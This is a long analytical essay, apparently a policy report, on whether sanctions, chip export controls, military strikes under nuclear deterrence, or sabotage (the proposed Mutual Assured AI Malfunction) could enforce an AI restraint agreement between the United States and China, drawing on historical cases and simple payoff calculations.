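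Other countries can help a sanctioned state by trading with it or giving it aid. Specialists call such a helper a "black knight". In the data of Hufbauer and colleagues, targets received this help in 23 percent of failed sanctions cases and 11 percent of successful ones. Cases with a black knight lasted more than 13 years on average, compared with less than six years for cases without one. Some of this difference in length arises because long disputes give helpers more time to appear.

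Sanctions also do less damage when the target has time to prepare. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the League of Nations restricted its credit and trade but left out oil, and Italy used the time to become more self-sufficient. Russia had even longer to prepare. As Iacoviello describes, Western governments added sanctions in steps after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and Russia had adapted its supply chains by the time of its full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Goods then reached Russia through China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, and weak enforcement helped prevent a collapse in its trade.

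According to Felbermayr and colleagues, scholars almost universally expected the 2022 sanctions to do serious economic damage without inducing Russia to leave Ukraine. In 1990, by contrast, many economists had expected sanctions to get Iraq out of Kuwait within a year. Russia shows that sanctions can hurt a large nuclear power without ending a policy it considers vital.

Even well-enforced sanctions may cost a state less than it expects to gain by defecting. Excluding Iraq, whose losses in the 1990s were exceptional, successful sanctions in the data of Hufbauer and colleagues cost the target an average of 3.3 percent of its national product, and failed ones 1.6 percent. Losses of that size can persuade a government to release a prisoner, but they are unlikely to move one that expects superintelligence to bring lasting economic and military dominance, or that fears a rival is about to achieve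 it. Sanctions can take away only what the target gains from dealing with the states imposing them, and that amount does not limit how much the target values winning the AI race.

### What the punisher pays

Sanctions cost the sender too, and a rival that knows this will doubt the threat. Take a state that has discovered cheating. Suppose that sanctions would cost it k and have a chance p of bringing the cheater back to mutual restraint. If they worked, the sender's payoff would rise by 1.9, from the 0.6 it gets by holding back alone to 2.5. Imposing them is better than doing nothing when

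1.9 × p > k.

If sanctions succeed 34 percent of the time, the sender could bear a loss of up to about 0.65. The limit falls to 0.36 at 19 percent, the success rate against antagonists, and to about 0.08 at Pape's 4 percent.

But a state that has discovered cheating can also start racing again, for a payoff of 1.0. Imposing sanctions without racing is better only if 1.9 × p − k is more than 0.4. Even if the sanctions did the sender no harm (k = 0), they would need a 21 percent chance of success. The sender would more plausibly race and impose sanctions at the same time. Success would then raise its payoff from 1.0 to 2.5, so it would accept a loss of up to 1.5 × p from the sanctions, or about 0.29 at a success rate of 19 percent.

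These calculations leave out the time sanctions take to work. In the cases that Hufbauer and colleagues count as successes, sanctions took 4.4 years on average. Morgan and colleagues, who include threats and minor trade disputes, find that about half of cases end within a year. Chinese models are only about seven months behind, so on either estimate a state could be overtaken while it waits for sanctions to work.

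*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) presents an early model of AI races in which a developer that takes safety precautions can slow down one that skips them, but slows itself as well. Punishment made development safer under some conditions but held back useful innovation under others. Rewarding safe developers avoided holding back innovation. The model covers many developers who copy whatever strategy does well, so it does not predict how two governments would behave. But a government that imposes sanctions faces the same difficulty as a developer that punishes others in the model, because enforcing the rules makes it fall behind in the race.

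Governments often respond to the cost by choosing milder sanctions. Felbermayr and colleagues report that complete trade bans affected 3 percent of country pairs in the early 1990s but have affected less than 0.1 percent since 2003, a decline they attribute to the bans' collateral damage. Milder sanctions are easier to keep up but hurt the target less, so making the threat more believable tends to make the penalty smaller.

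India and Pakistan show how quickly a country can lose interest in sanctions it has imposed. Both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The Glenn Amendment, an American law from 1994, required sanctions on any state that did so, so both governments could expect them. Pakistan tested about two weeks after India, even though it had just seen the law take effect. Hufbauer and colleagues describe the wider international reaction as measured and indecisive. The sanctions also put American farmers and other exporters at risk of losing contracts, and in 1999 Congress allowed the president to waive many of them. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Washington needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan and lifted most of the remaining sanctions, although India and Pakistan had both kept their weapons.

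A law can make sanctions begin automatically, but it can't determine how long they last, because the other aims of the state imposing them keep changing. In 2025, while trying to arrange peace in Ukraine, the Trump administration added only 74 Russian people and organisations to the main American sanctions list. CNAS (2026) judges that it was much more restrained towards Russia than the Biden administration had been.

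### The dilemma among the punishers

Sanctions against a large economy need many states to impose them, and each state would prefer that the others bear the cost. This creates a second prisoner's dilemma, this one among the states that want to punish.

Suppose the United States, the European Union and Japan all want China to return to an agreement. Each one that joins sanctions against China makes success more likely, which is worth 0.2 to each of the three, but loses 0.3 in trade. If all three join, each gains 0.6 and loses 0.3, for a net gain of 0.3. If one stays out while the other two join, it gains 0.4 and loses nothing. If nobody joins, all get nothing, and a state that joins alone has a net loss of 0.1. Whatever the others do, each is 0.1 better off staying out. All three therefore stay out, although all would have preferred joint sanctions.

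In practice the temptation may be greater, because a state that stays out can take over the business that the others give up. The United States has tried to prevent this with secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign companies for trading with the target. Iacoviello regards a credible threat of them as essential to enforcement. Hufbauer and colleagues are much more sceptical, arguing that attempts to force allies into line have been extremely costly and have never been effective. They note that Britain and other countries passed laws forbidding their companies to comply. Secondary sanctions also place a further burden on the state that enforces them. When Congress threatened European investors in Iranian oil and gas in 1996, the government ended up waiving the penalties.

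The evidence on coalitions is mixed. Morgan and colleagues found that the target gave in at least partly in 51 percent of cases with several senders and 31 percent with one. Drezner (2000) found the opposite relationship. Hufbauer and colleagues found that cooperation made no difference overall but was more common among successes when the sender wanted a major change. Their explanation could account for both patterns. A coalition can cut off more of the target's trade, but it takes time to assemble, and its members may agree only on weak measures. A demand that China stop a leading AI project would be for the kind of major change that most requires help from other countries.

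The United Nations Security Council could in principle solve the problem by obliging every member state to take part. A resolution imposing sanctions needs nine votes out of 15, and none of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) may vote against it. A permanent member can therefore veto sanctions on itself or on a friendly state. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a draft resolution that deplored its invasion of Ukraine but imposed no sanctions.

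No permanent member of the UN Security Council, each of which holds a veto, has ever been a target of the Council's mandatory sanctions. Pape counts two sets of these sanctions between 1945 and 1990, against Rhodesia and South Africa, and eight between 1991 and 1994, against targets such as Iraq, Libya and Haiti. North Korea, which has nuclear weapons but no veto, has been under UN sanctions since 2006 and has continued its nuclear programme. An AI agreement that relied on the Council for enforcement could bind smaller states but not the United States or China, whose restraint matters most. Groups of states could still impose sanctions without the Council, as Western countries did against Russia, but each would again have an incentive to leave the economic losses to the others.

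### Preventing a programme is easier than stopping one

The strongest evidence that sanctions can deter comes from efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) studied countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American nonproliferation sanctions, and the histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes. He found that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible, they had not halted nuclear weapons programmes already under way but had discouraged other states from starting them.

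The states that held back were those that depended most on the United States for trade and security. They could see what they would lose by starting a nuclear programme and never began one, so they do not appear in any list of sanctions. The states that went ahead were isolated regimes with less to lose. The sanctions that the United States imposed therefore had a poor record, even though the threat of sanctions was deterring other states. According to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of the researcher, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since. South Korea and Taiwan gave theirs up after starting, which suggests that enough dependence can sometimes also stop a programme already under way.

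Other factors explain part of the decline. In a review discussion published by ISSF, a forum on international security, one critic argued that Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which worked with the United States to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Others pointed to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in the mid-1970s by countries that exported nuclear technology. If states had trouble buying what they needed, fewer would have started a programme even without a threat of sanctions.

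The finding suggests that sanctions would do little to enforce an agreement between the United States and China, because China does not rely on American protection and its AI programme is well under way. Sanctions may work better against third countries. If the United States and China agreed to hold back, they would also need to keep others from taking their place, and many states with the talent to build advanced AI depend on one of the two for security, markets or chips. South Korea, for example, still relies on its American alliance. Sanctions might therefore help the two powers stop other countries from undermining an agreement, even if neither could use them to make the other comply.

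### Chip controls and the difference between slowing and deterring

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Later rules tightened the restrictions. In its last month, the Biden administration added 40 more foreign organisations to its restricted list, and CNAS reports that most were Chinese organisations involved in AI research or chip production.

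These measures exploit a chokepoint in the supply of advanced chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML supplies the machines needed to print the most advanced ones. A few friendly governments can therefore withhold chips and machines that China cannot easily buy elsewhere. The dilemma among punishers is also milder than usual, because the United States has to persuade only a handful of countries to join.

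A state can use a chokepoint for punishment or denial. Punishment harms the target to make it abandon a policy, while denial takes away the means of carrying the policy out, whether or not the target changes its mind. Pape reserves the term "economic sanctions" for attempts to coerce a country by lowering its general welfare, and calls it a "strategic embargo" when a state withholds critical goods to limit an adversary's military power. The chip controls mostly belong in the second category. Iacoviello sees little expectation that the United States will lift them in the foreseeable future, whatever China does. A permanent restriction lowers China's payoff from keeping an agreement as well as from breaking it, so it cannot serve as a penalty for breaking it.

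Denial can still reduce the temptation to race by making a race harder to win. In the first RAND example, accelerating alone was worth 1.6, more than the shared cost of 1. If a chip shortage halved how much accelerating raises China's chance of coming first, accelerating alone would be worth only 0.8. That is less than the shared cost, so China would no longer gain by breaking mutual restraint.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, a follower is harder to restrain than an equal because it has a smaller chance of a safe win to protect. Chip controls that leave China further behind could therefore make it less willing to accept a pause. Which effect is larger depends on whether the controls mainly limit what China could gain from a sprint or mainly keep it in second place. Neither model includes the possibility that the target will build its own supply, which would make the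 controls less effective over time.

Iacoviello cites China's investment in chip manufacturing after the American controls as an example of a target that moves towards self-reliance instead of changing its policy. The restrictions also left gaps, since for a long time Chinese companies could use advanced chips in data centres outside China. According to figures that Ahmed reports, American measures may add about two months to China's lag. That delay would be a real gain for the United States, and perhaps allow time for safety work, but the Chinese government has not given up advanced AI.

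China can also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in the magnets of cars, missiles and many other machines. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods, China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths and related magnets. Shortages soon forced some foreign carmakers to halt production. On October 9, China announced much wider controls, which would have covered some foreign-made products containing Chinese rare earths and let officials decide case by case on supplies for advanced chips. President Trump then threatened an additional 100 percent tariff.

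Three weeks later, Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea and agreed to a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year. In return, the United States cut tariffs and suspended, also for a year, a recent rule that extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by organisations already on its lists. Retaliation had made Washington suspend this extension, but the main American controls on advanced chips remained.

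The episode shows that a punisher has to include retaliation in the cost k, and that a target with its own chokepoint can choose when to retaliate and which industry to hit. If American sanctions had a 19 percent chance of bringing China back to an agreement and cost the United States 0.2 in lost trade, they would be worth imposing alongside a resumed race. If Chinese retaliation cost another 0.2, the total of 0.4 would exceed the limit of about 0.29 and the sanctions would no longer be worth imposing, which China would know before it decided whether to cheat.

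By late November 2026, the United States was combining restriction with trade. VOA reports that it still limited China's access to high-end chips but allowed some sales under licence, including Nvidia's H200 processors. Licensed sales could in theory turn denial into a more useful punishment. A buyer that receives chips year after year has something to lose, and a government can withdraw a licence far faster than it can assemble a coalition. For that to deter cheating on an AI agreement, Washington would have to tie the licences to the agreement and keep them in place while China complied. The sales would also add to China's computing power in the meantime, and China could stockpile chips before it cheated. (Trade terms written into the agreement itself belong with the later section on making one worth keeping.)

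Even when sanctions do not reverse a policy, they can deter states from starting it and slow those that already have. Hufbauer and colleagues cite research suggesting that sanctioning one party to a military conflict modestly discourages that party and similar countries from starting new conflicts over the next five years. Sanctions can also add to another punishment. In Gan's example, a cheater loses 2.2 when its rival resumes racing. If sanctions added 0.5 to that loss, the chance of detection needed for deterrence would fall from 32 percent to about 26 percent, provided that the cheater believed the sender would impose them.

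## Why nuclear weapons make force a poor threat

A state that catches its rival cheating on an AI agreement could fire missiles at the rival's data centres, chip factories or power stations. An attack could do its damage within hours, whereas sanctions can take years and require a coalition of trading partners. But the United States and China could each answer with nuclear weapons, so a government that threatens force has to be willing to risk nuclear war.

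### Hurting an enemy without defeating its army

Until nuclear weapons existed, a state generally had to defeat an enemy's army before it could seize or destroy the enemy's cities. A state with nuclear missiles can destroy those cities even while its own army is losing. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that this was the most important change nuclear weapons made.

Nuclear powers try to build a second-strike capability, meaning forces that could still retaliate after an attack meant to destroy them. They spread their weapons among submarines, mobile launchers and aircraft so that no attacker can count on destroying them all. When both sides have this capability, neither can protect its cities by striking first.

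The political scientist James Fearon applies the argument to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). His main example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 percent of America's, and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a state would have needed a powerful ally to hold off a determined great power. North Korea can now deter an invasion alone, as long as some of its nuclear weapons would survive a first attack. The United States has thousands more warheads but cannot safely invade, and neither its military superiority nor sanctions have stopped North Korea's nuclear programme.

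Fearon compares conflict between great powers without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength matter most. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side willing to accept more risk wins. A weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the issue. Kim Jong Un, for instance, probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

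The outcome of a dispute over a broken AI agreement would therefore depend on how much each government cared about the violation and how much risk it would accept, rather than on which had the bigger economy or better AI.

### What chance of nuclear war a strike can justify

Suppose the United States discovers that China is cheating, and that it can either bomb the project or resume the race. Resuming the race is worth 1.0 (P). Bombing brings back mutual restraint, worth 2.5 (R), unless it leads to nuclear war, which is worth −100. If n is the chance of nuclear war, bombing is the better choice when

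(1 − n) × 2.5 − 100 × n > 1.0,

which means that n has to be below 1.5 / 102.5, or about 1.5 percent.

Suppose the United States discovers the cheating too late to catch up and values defeat at −50. The right-hand side of the formula then falls from 1.0 to −50, and bombing becomes the better choice whenever n is below 52.5 / 102.5, or about 51 percent.

Both limits assume that bombing always stops the project if it does not start a nuclear war. If it works only half the time, and otherwise leaves the attacker where it would have been without a strike, the limits fall:

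| What the state expects if it does not strike | Value | Highest acceptable n if strikes always work | Highest acceptable n if they work half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| It resumes the race | 1.0 | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| It loses the race and is ruined | −50 | 51% | 34% |

The values of −100 and −50 are illustrative, and the limits depend heavily on them. If nuclear war were valued at −1,000, the limits for a strike that always works would be about 0.15 and 5 percent. Gan's table can't be used to set these values, because it scores the loss of everything at roughly zero. On that scale, a government should accept a 60 percent chance of nuclear war to end an AI race. It is hard to imagine a government accepting that risk.

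On any plausible estimate, a threat to use force against an ordinary violation, such as a data centre somewhat larger than the agreement allows, has almost no credibility. China knows that no adviser could assure a US president that bombing the Chinese mainland carried less than a 1.5 percent chance of nuclear war.

A threat of force may become credible when a government believes that losing the race would be ruinous and that racing is no longer an option. Governments are most likely to believe this late in the race, when the cheater is close to success. Force is therefore least credible early on, when stopping a violation would be easiest. A cheater that understands this can advance in steps that are each too small to justify a war.

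An agreement might make a strike somewhat less dangerous. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage would allow a coalition to threaten military action in extreme cases, such as when an AI system poses a clear and imminent threat to international security. He distinguishes this from a pre-emptive strike because the target would have broken well-defined rules. A government that knew which act would bring an attack, and how far the attack would go, might be less likely to mistake it for the start of a larger war. But that government would still choose its own response, and it might not believe the attacker's assurances.

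### Which nuclear programmes states have attacked

Attacks on nuclear weapons programmes are the closest precedent, and the best-known ones all hit countries that did not yet have the bomb. Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, and in September 2007 they destroyed a reactor that Syria was building. Neither country retaliated with a major attack, though Iraq later put far more money and people into a secret weapons programme.

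Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days in June 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known uranium-enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have never been able to visit. A second war began on February 28, 2026, and Reuters (2026) reported in March that the attackers had hit the entrances to the underground plant at Natanz again. The American Nuclear Society's *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities* reports that an attack on March 27 put the heavy water plant at Khondab out of operation.

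The bombing did great damage but left outsiders knowing less about what remained. Before June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, not far from the 90 percent needed for a bomb. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the fate of that stockpile has been uncertain since. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but had no access to Iran's other facilities.

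Even without nuclear weapons, Iran has made the war expensive for others. Iran's top security official said on December 4, 2026 that the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil route, would stay closed until Iran got seven concessions, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. The United States was blockading Iranian ports, and President Trump said new Israeli strikes would "make sense".

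A strike on an AI project would probably also end inspections. The target could keep copies of its models elsewhere, and most of the researchers who knew how to build them would survive.

North Korea has tested nuclear weapons repeatedly since 2006, yet no state has bombed its nuclear sites. Its nuclear weapons are one reason, but Fearon notes that Seoul is also close enough to the border for North Korea to devastate it with conventional missiles.

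The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China had a bomb. Burr and Richelson (2000) use declassified documents to reconstruct the episode in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. President Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". An official remembered him wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities. His administration drew up contingency plans for air attacks and discussed a raid by Taiwanese commandos.

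Kennedy also wanted the Soviet Union to help, or at least not to object. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*, he had the diplomat Averell Harriman ask the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for his views on a Chinese bomb. Khrushchev did not answer. The American military chiefs had meanwhile studied every option from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on the Chinese sites. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) notes that the chiefs found "no guarantee" that any of them would make China accept a ban on nuclear tests.

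Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, supplied the main arguments against a strike on China's nuclear programme. The United States could not be sure of destroying all of it, China could rebuild it, and acting alone would do major, lasting political damage. He also questioned how much a Chinese bomb would matter. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes the study's conclusion that "present policies require no change". According to the study, the United States would remain so much stronger that even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not remove the "basic asymmetry".

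In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers opposed an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear plants by the United States alone. Johnson was also running for election and wanted to avoid a confrontation. China tested its first bomb on October 16. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but it used enriched uranium, so an attack based on their estimates might have focused on the wrong plants.

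Robert Johnson's analysis raised the value of doing nothing in the strike formula. Officials who thought a Chinese bomb would be ruinous could justify a large risk of war to prevent it, but those who accepted his analysis could justify very little. Washington decided against an attack even though China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. A strike on China's AI projects today would have the same problems of finding every target and preventing reconstruction, and it would also risk nuclear retaliation.

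### Threats that leave something to chance

A state can use the fear of nuclear war without committing to start one. It can put its forces on alert or move missiles forward, which creates some chance that events will escalate out of control. This is brinkmanship, which Schelling described as a threat that "leaves something to chance".

Brinkmanship is a poor way to enforce an agreement because it requires setting the chance of a nuclear war to within about half a percentage point, which nobody can do. In the enforcement condition, a nuclear war would reduce a successful cheater's payoff from 3.2 to −100, a loss of 103.2. Cheating gains only 0.7, so a chance of nuclear war of about 0.7 percent is enough to deter it. The other side would accept a chance of up to 1.5 percent if this restored mutual restraint. The threat would therefore deter the cheater and be worth making only if the risk stayed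 between these two figures, at 1 percent for example.

The result is much more alarming if both governments believe that losing means ruin. The United States would accept a risk of nuclear war of up to 51 percent to avoid a defeat it valued at −50. If China valued success at 3.2 and being stopped at −50, it would accept up to 52 percent. Neither side would then have reason to give way until the risk reached about 50 percent.

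Leaders have seldom taken such gambles. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) find in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, that leaders often passed up chances to use their nuclear arsenals as leverage, even when this might mean political defeat. Brinkmanship requires giving up some control over events, and leaders prefer to keep it.

Their evidence comes from 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded that another change its behaviour or give something up, and threatened force if it refused. These are compellent threats, unlike deterrent threats, which aim to prevent an act. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of the book, reports that threats by nuclear-armed states succeeded 20 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for other states. The rate was 16 percent when only the threatening side had nuclear weapons.

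Sechser and Fuhrmann give three reasons why nuclear threats are a poor way to enforce demands. First, nuclear weapons are no use for seizing territory or freeing hostages, and they may destroy what the two sides are fighting over. Second, using them would bring sanctions, isolation and new enemies. Third, the state making a demand rarely has its own survival at stake, so the target doubts that it would accept those consequences. Britain's bomb did not make Egypt reopen the Suez Canal in 1956, and the American arsenal did not get Iraq out of Kuwait without a war in 1991.

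A warning not to cheat is a deterrent threat, while a demand to shut down a secret project is a compellent one, so the data apply mainly after cheating has begun. They also apply better to ordinary violations than to a final sprint to superintelligence, because a government that expected a rival's AI to ruin it would have its survival at stake, unlike most of the states in the data.

Other scholars dispute what the low success rates mean. In a 2013 study discussed in CNAS (2014), Matthew Kroenig found that the state with more nuclear weapons tends to win a crisis. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that about 85 percent of the crises in the dataset behind such findings contain no coercive threat. For example, the dataset counts the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo as an American victory over the Soviet Union, although Washington had demanded nothing from Moscow. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable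 XI-15* on Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, Kyle Beardsley in turn doubts some of their decisions about which side was the challenger, including in the Cuban missile crisis.

Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, think both camps neglect how states get into crises. A government that expects to lose a nuclear confrontation will usually avoid it, so the crises that do occur are between well-matched opponents, and either side may win. Nuclear superiority should help more when a threat takes the target by surprise. Their earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), puts the success rate of nuclear compellent threats at 30 percent.

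After border fighting in 1969, the Soviet Union hinted that it might attack China's nuclear sites, and China returned to talks that autumn. China had tested nuclear weapons by then but had few means of delivering them. The case suggests that a threat of force can work against a nuclear-armed state that cannot reliably retaliate after being attacked. China now has submarines and mobile missiles that would make such an attack far riskier.

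Nuclear weapons have not prevented every attack on the states that own them. The more confident two states are that neither will start a nuclear war, the safer each may feel starting a small one. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. In early 1999, less than a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers posing as militants occupied mountain posts on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir, near Kargil. India recaptured many of the posts in about two months of fighting that killed hundreds on each side. It used its air force but ordered pilots not to cross the line. Pakistan withdrew in July, under American pressure.

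Fear of nuclear war probably helped to keep the fighting small. It is less clear whether that fear also encouraged Pakistan to start the fighting, because its generals had considered a similar operation years before the nuclear tests. In May 2025, India went further and hit air bases deep inside Pakistan before the two countries agreed to a ceasefire.

A strike small enough to seem unlikely to start a nuclear war, such as bombing one remote data centre, would probably do too little damage. Karl Mueller, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that crippling America's extensive AI industry from the air would take more than a few "low-casualty pinpricks". He also thinks that some attacks are too limited or ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response, though neither side can know in advance where that threshold is. This uncertainty favours attacks that a government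 can deny, such as the sabotage examined in the next section.

### Whether advanced AI could cancel nuclear deterrence

This assumes that the target could still retaliate. Some people expect superintelligence to change that by helping a state either destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or defend against them almost perfectly. That state could then threaten force at little risk to itself. Fearon considers both developments unlikely.

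A disarming first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. If there were 100 targets and the attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 100 would be about 37 percent (0.99^100). If one surviving weapon meant nuclear retaliation, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.985 percent per target to bring the risk of retaliation below the 1.5 percent limit.

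A real attack would also depend on thousands of sensors, missiles and people working as intended, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent AI could reliably estimate the attack's chances of success. The defender could make the problem harder by using decoys or hiding weapons at sea. It could also choose at random where to move its forces, and no AI could predict the choice without access to the result.

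A cyberattack might disable a rival's weapons without destroying them. Fearon argues that the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to bomb the rival or overthrow its government. States can also protect their nuclear systems by isolating them more strictly from outside networks and distributing secret codes on paper.

A near-perfect missile defence would have to cope with large numbers of decoys and with hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably. Even if it stopped every missile, a rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country or send them into its ports on underwater drones. As Fearon points out, governments have not managed to keep out drugs, and Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields there.

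The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, the American military academy, takes the danger to second-strike forces somewhat more seriously. AI might find submarines from tiny disturbances in the water, or track mobile missiles continuously. But it would also help hide these forces, for instance by directing underwater drones that imitate submarines. Any lead might be brief and hard to measure, and this uncertainty could speed up an arms race while making a first strike less tempting.

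Fearon's replies have limits. He concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he considers this fanciful. Many of his countermeasures also take time, which a state that suddenly fell behind might not have. The attacker would need time too, because it would have to build and deploy any new weapons its AI designed. Even small improvements in first-strike capability could be dangerous in a crisis if each side feared that the other was about to attack.

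If Fearon is right, losing the AI race would not expose a nuclear power to conquest, so −50 probably overstates the harm of defeat, and a strike would rarely make sense. But Mueller warns that leaders' expectations about advanced AI matter more for stability than what the technology can do. He cites Japan, which began a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and he can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly desperate if they faced a decisive defeat in the AI race.

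Even a weak belief that a rival's AI will cancel its nuclear deterrent can make a government more willing to strike. Suppose it sees a 10 percent chance that this will happen and ruin the country, and otherwise expects the race to continue. Not striking is then worth 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × (−50), or −4.1, and the highest chance of nuclear war the government would accept in order to strike rises from 1.5 to about 6.4 percent. If it sees a 50 percent chance of ruin, the limit is about 26 percent. A mistaken belief about what AI can do could therefore lead a government to start a war.

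China's leaders may not believe this. Mueller suggests that they might be content to let the United States develop advanced AI first, then copy it and put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AI that belonged to a private company. He advises whichever state leads the race not to exaggerate the military power that AI will bring. The American government would struggle to ensure this, because AI companies are heard more widely on the subject and attract investment by promising more.

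## Whether sabotage could deter a rival's AI project

A government that would not risk bombing a nuclear-armed rival might still secretly sabotage its AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a theory of deterrence based on such sabotage and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither side could start a nuclear war without being destroyed itself. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

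The sabotage would follow an escalation ladder, from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest step gives the target a chance to back down and shows the attacker whether it needs to go further.

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that great powers will follow MAIM by default, and they recommend that governments make the arrangement more stable, for instance by talking about which projects would provoke an attack. The prediction has four premises: states will fear a rival's attempt to build superintelligence alone, can see it coming, can disable it, and will judge the risk of retaliation worth taking.

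*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates the odds that a similar argument holds. It treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney sees a 70 percent chance that China will expect to be left almost powerless if only the United States has superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60 percent chance that Chinese sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent. The inputs are one researcher's judgement, but they show how an argument can be unlikely to hold even when each step is more likely than not.

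### Whether rivals will be afraid in time

The argument that states have reason to fear a rival's AI project depends on what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that the first state to do this might gain an overwhelming advantage or lose control of its AI. Either outcome would endanger its rivals. A promise to use the AI peacefully would not reassure them, because they could not enforce it afterwards.

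Some critics doubt that any state will get so far ahead. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that China could stay close to the United States, by theft if necessary. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay for RAND, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and at different times in different fields. He writes that most reports suggest Chinese experts also see the competition as gradual, and consider the spread of AI through the economy as important as having the best model.

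A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, agrees that a small gap in capability would give neither side much reason to sabotage the other. But a short lag in time can mean a large gap in capability if progress speeds up. If AI research became ten times faster, a seven-month lag would equal almost six years of progress at the old pace.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that intelligence agencies do not need to believe in superintelligence to spy on AI companies and prepare cyberattacks against them, because this is their ordinary work. This is a good reason to expect preparations, but political leaders would still have to order a serious attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence. They would be much more willing to take risks if a rival's AI were visibly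 and rapidly improving itself, but by then they would have little time to stop it.

### Where the red line would be

A red line is a limit a state says others must not cross. Hendrycks has suggested drawing one at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis objects that this line would come too late and be too hard to see. Companies automate their research gradually, so no single step would clearly cross it. *Triple Risk* suggests this automation has arguably begun, given how much AI engineering now relies on AI coding agents.

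Abecassis also notes that a company can cross the line unintentionally. A model that is better at programming in general will probably be better at AI research too. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can extend its abilities after training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from outside the company.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need a precisely defined threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive, yet no rival has shut down the American power grid. States could clarify their limits through talks, and if talks failed, a minor act of sabotage would show a rival that it had gone too far.

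An attack on the power grid is easier to deter, because a national blackout is a single event that everyone would recognise. A vague threat can deter an act clearly beyond any reasonable limit, but it is less useful against a company that automates slightly more of its research each month. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Rivals could monitor these more easily, but both sides would have to give up or delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

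### What happens when a government misreads its rival

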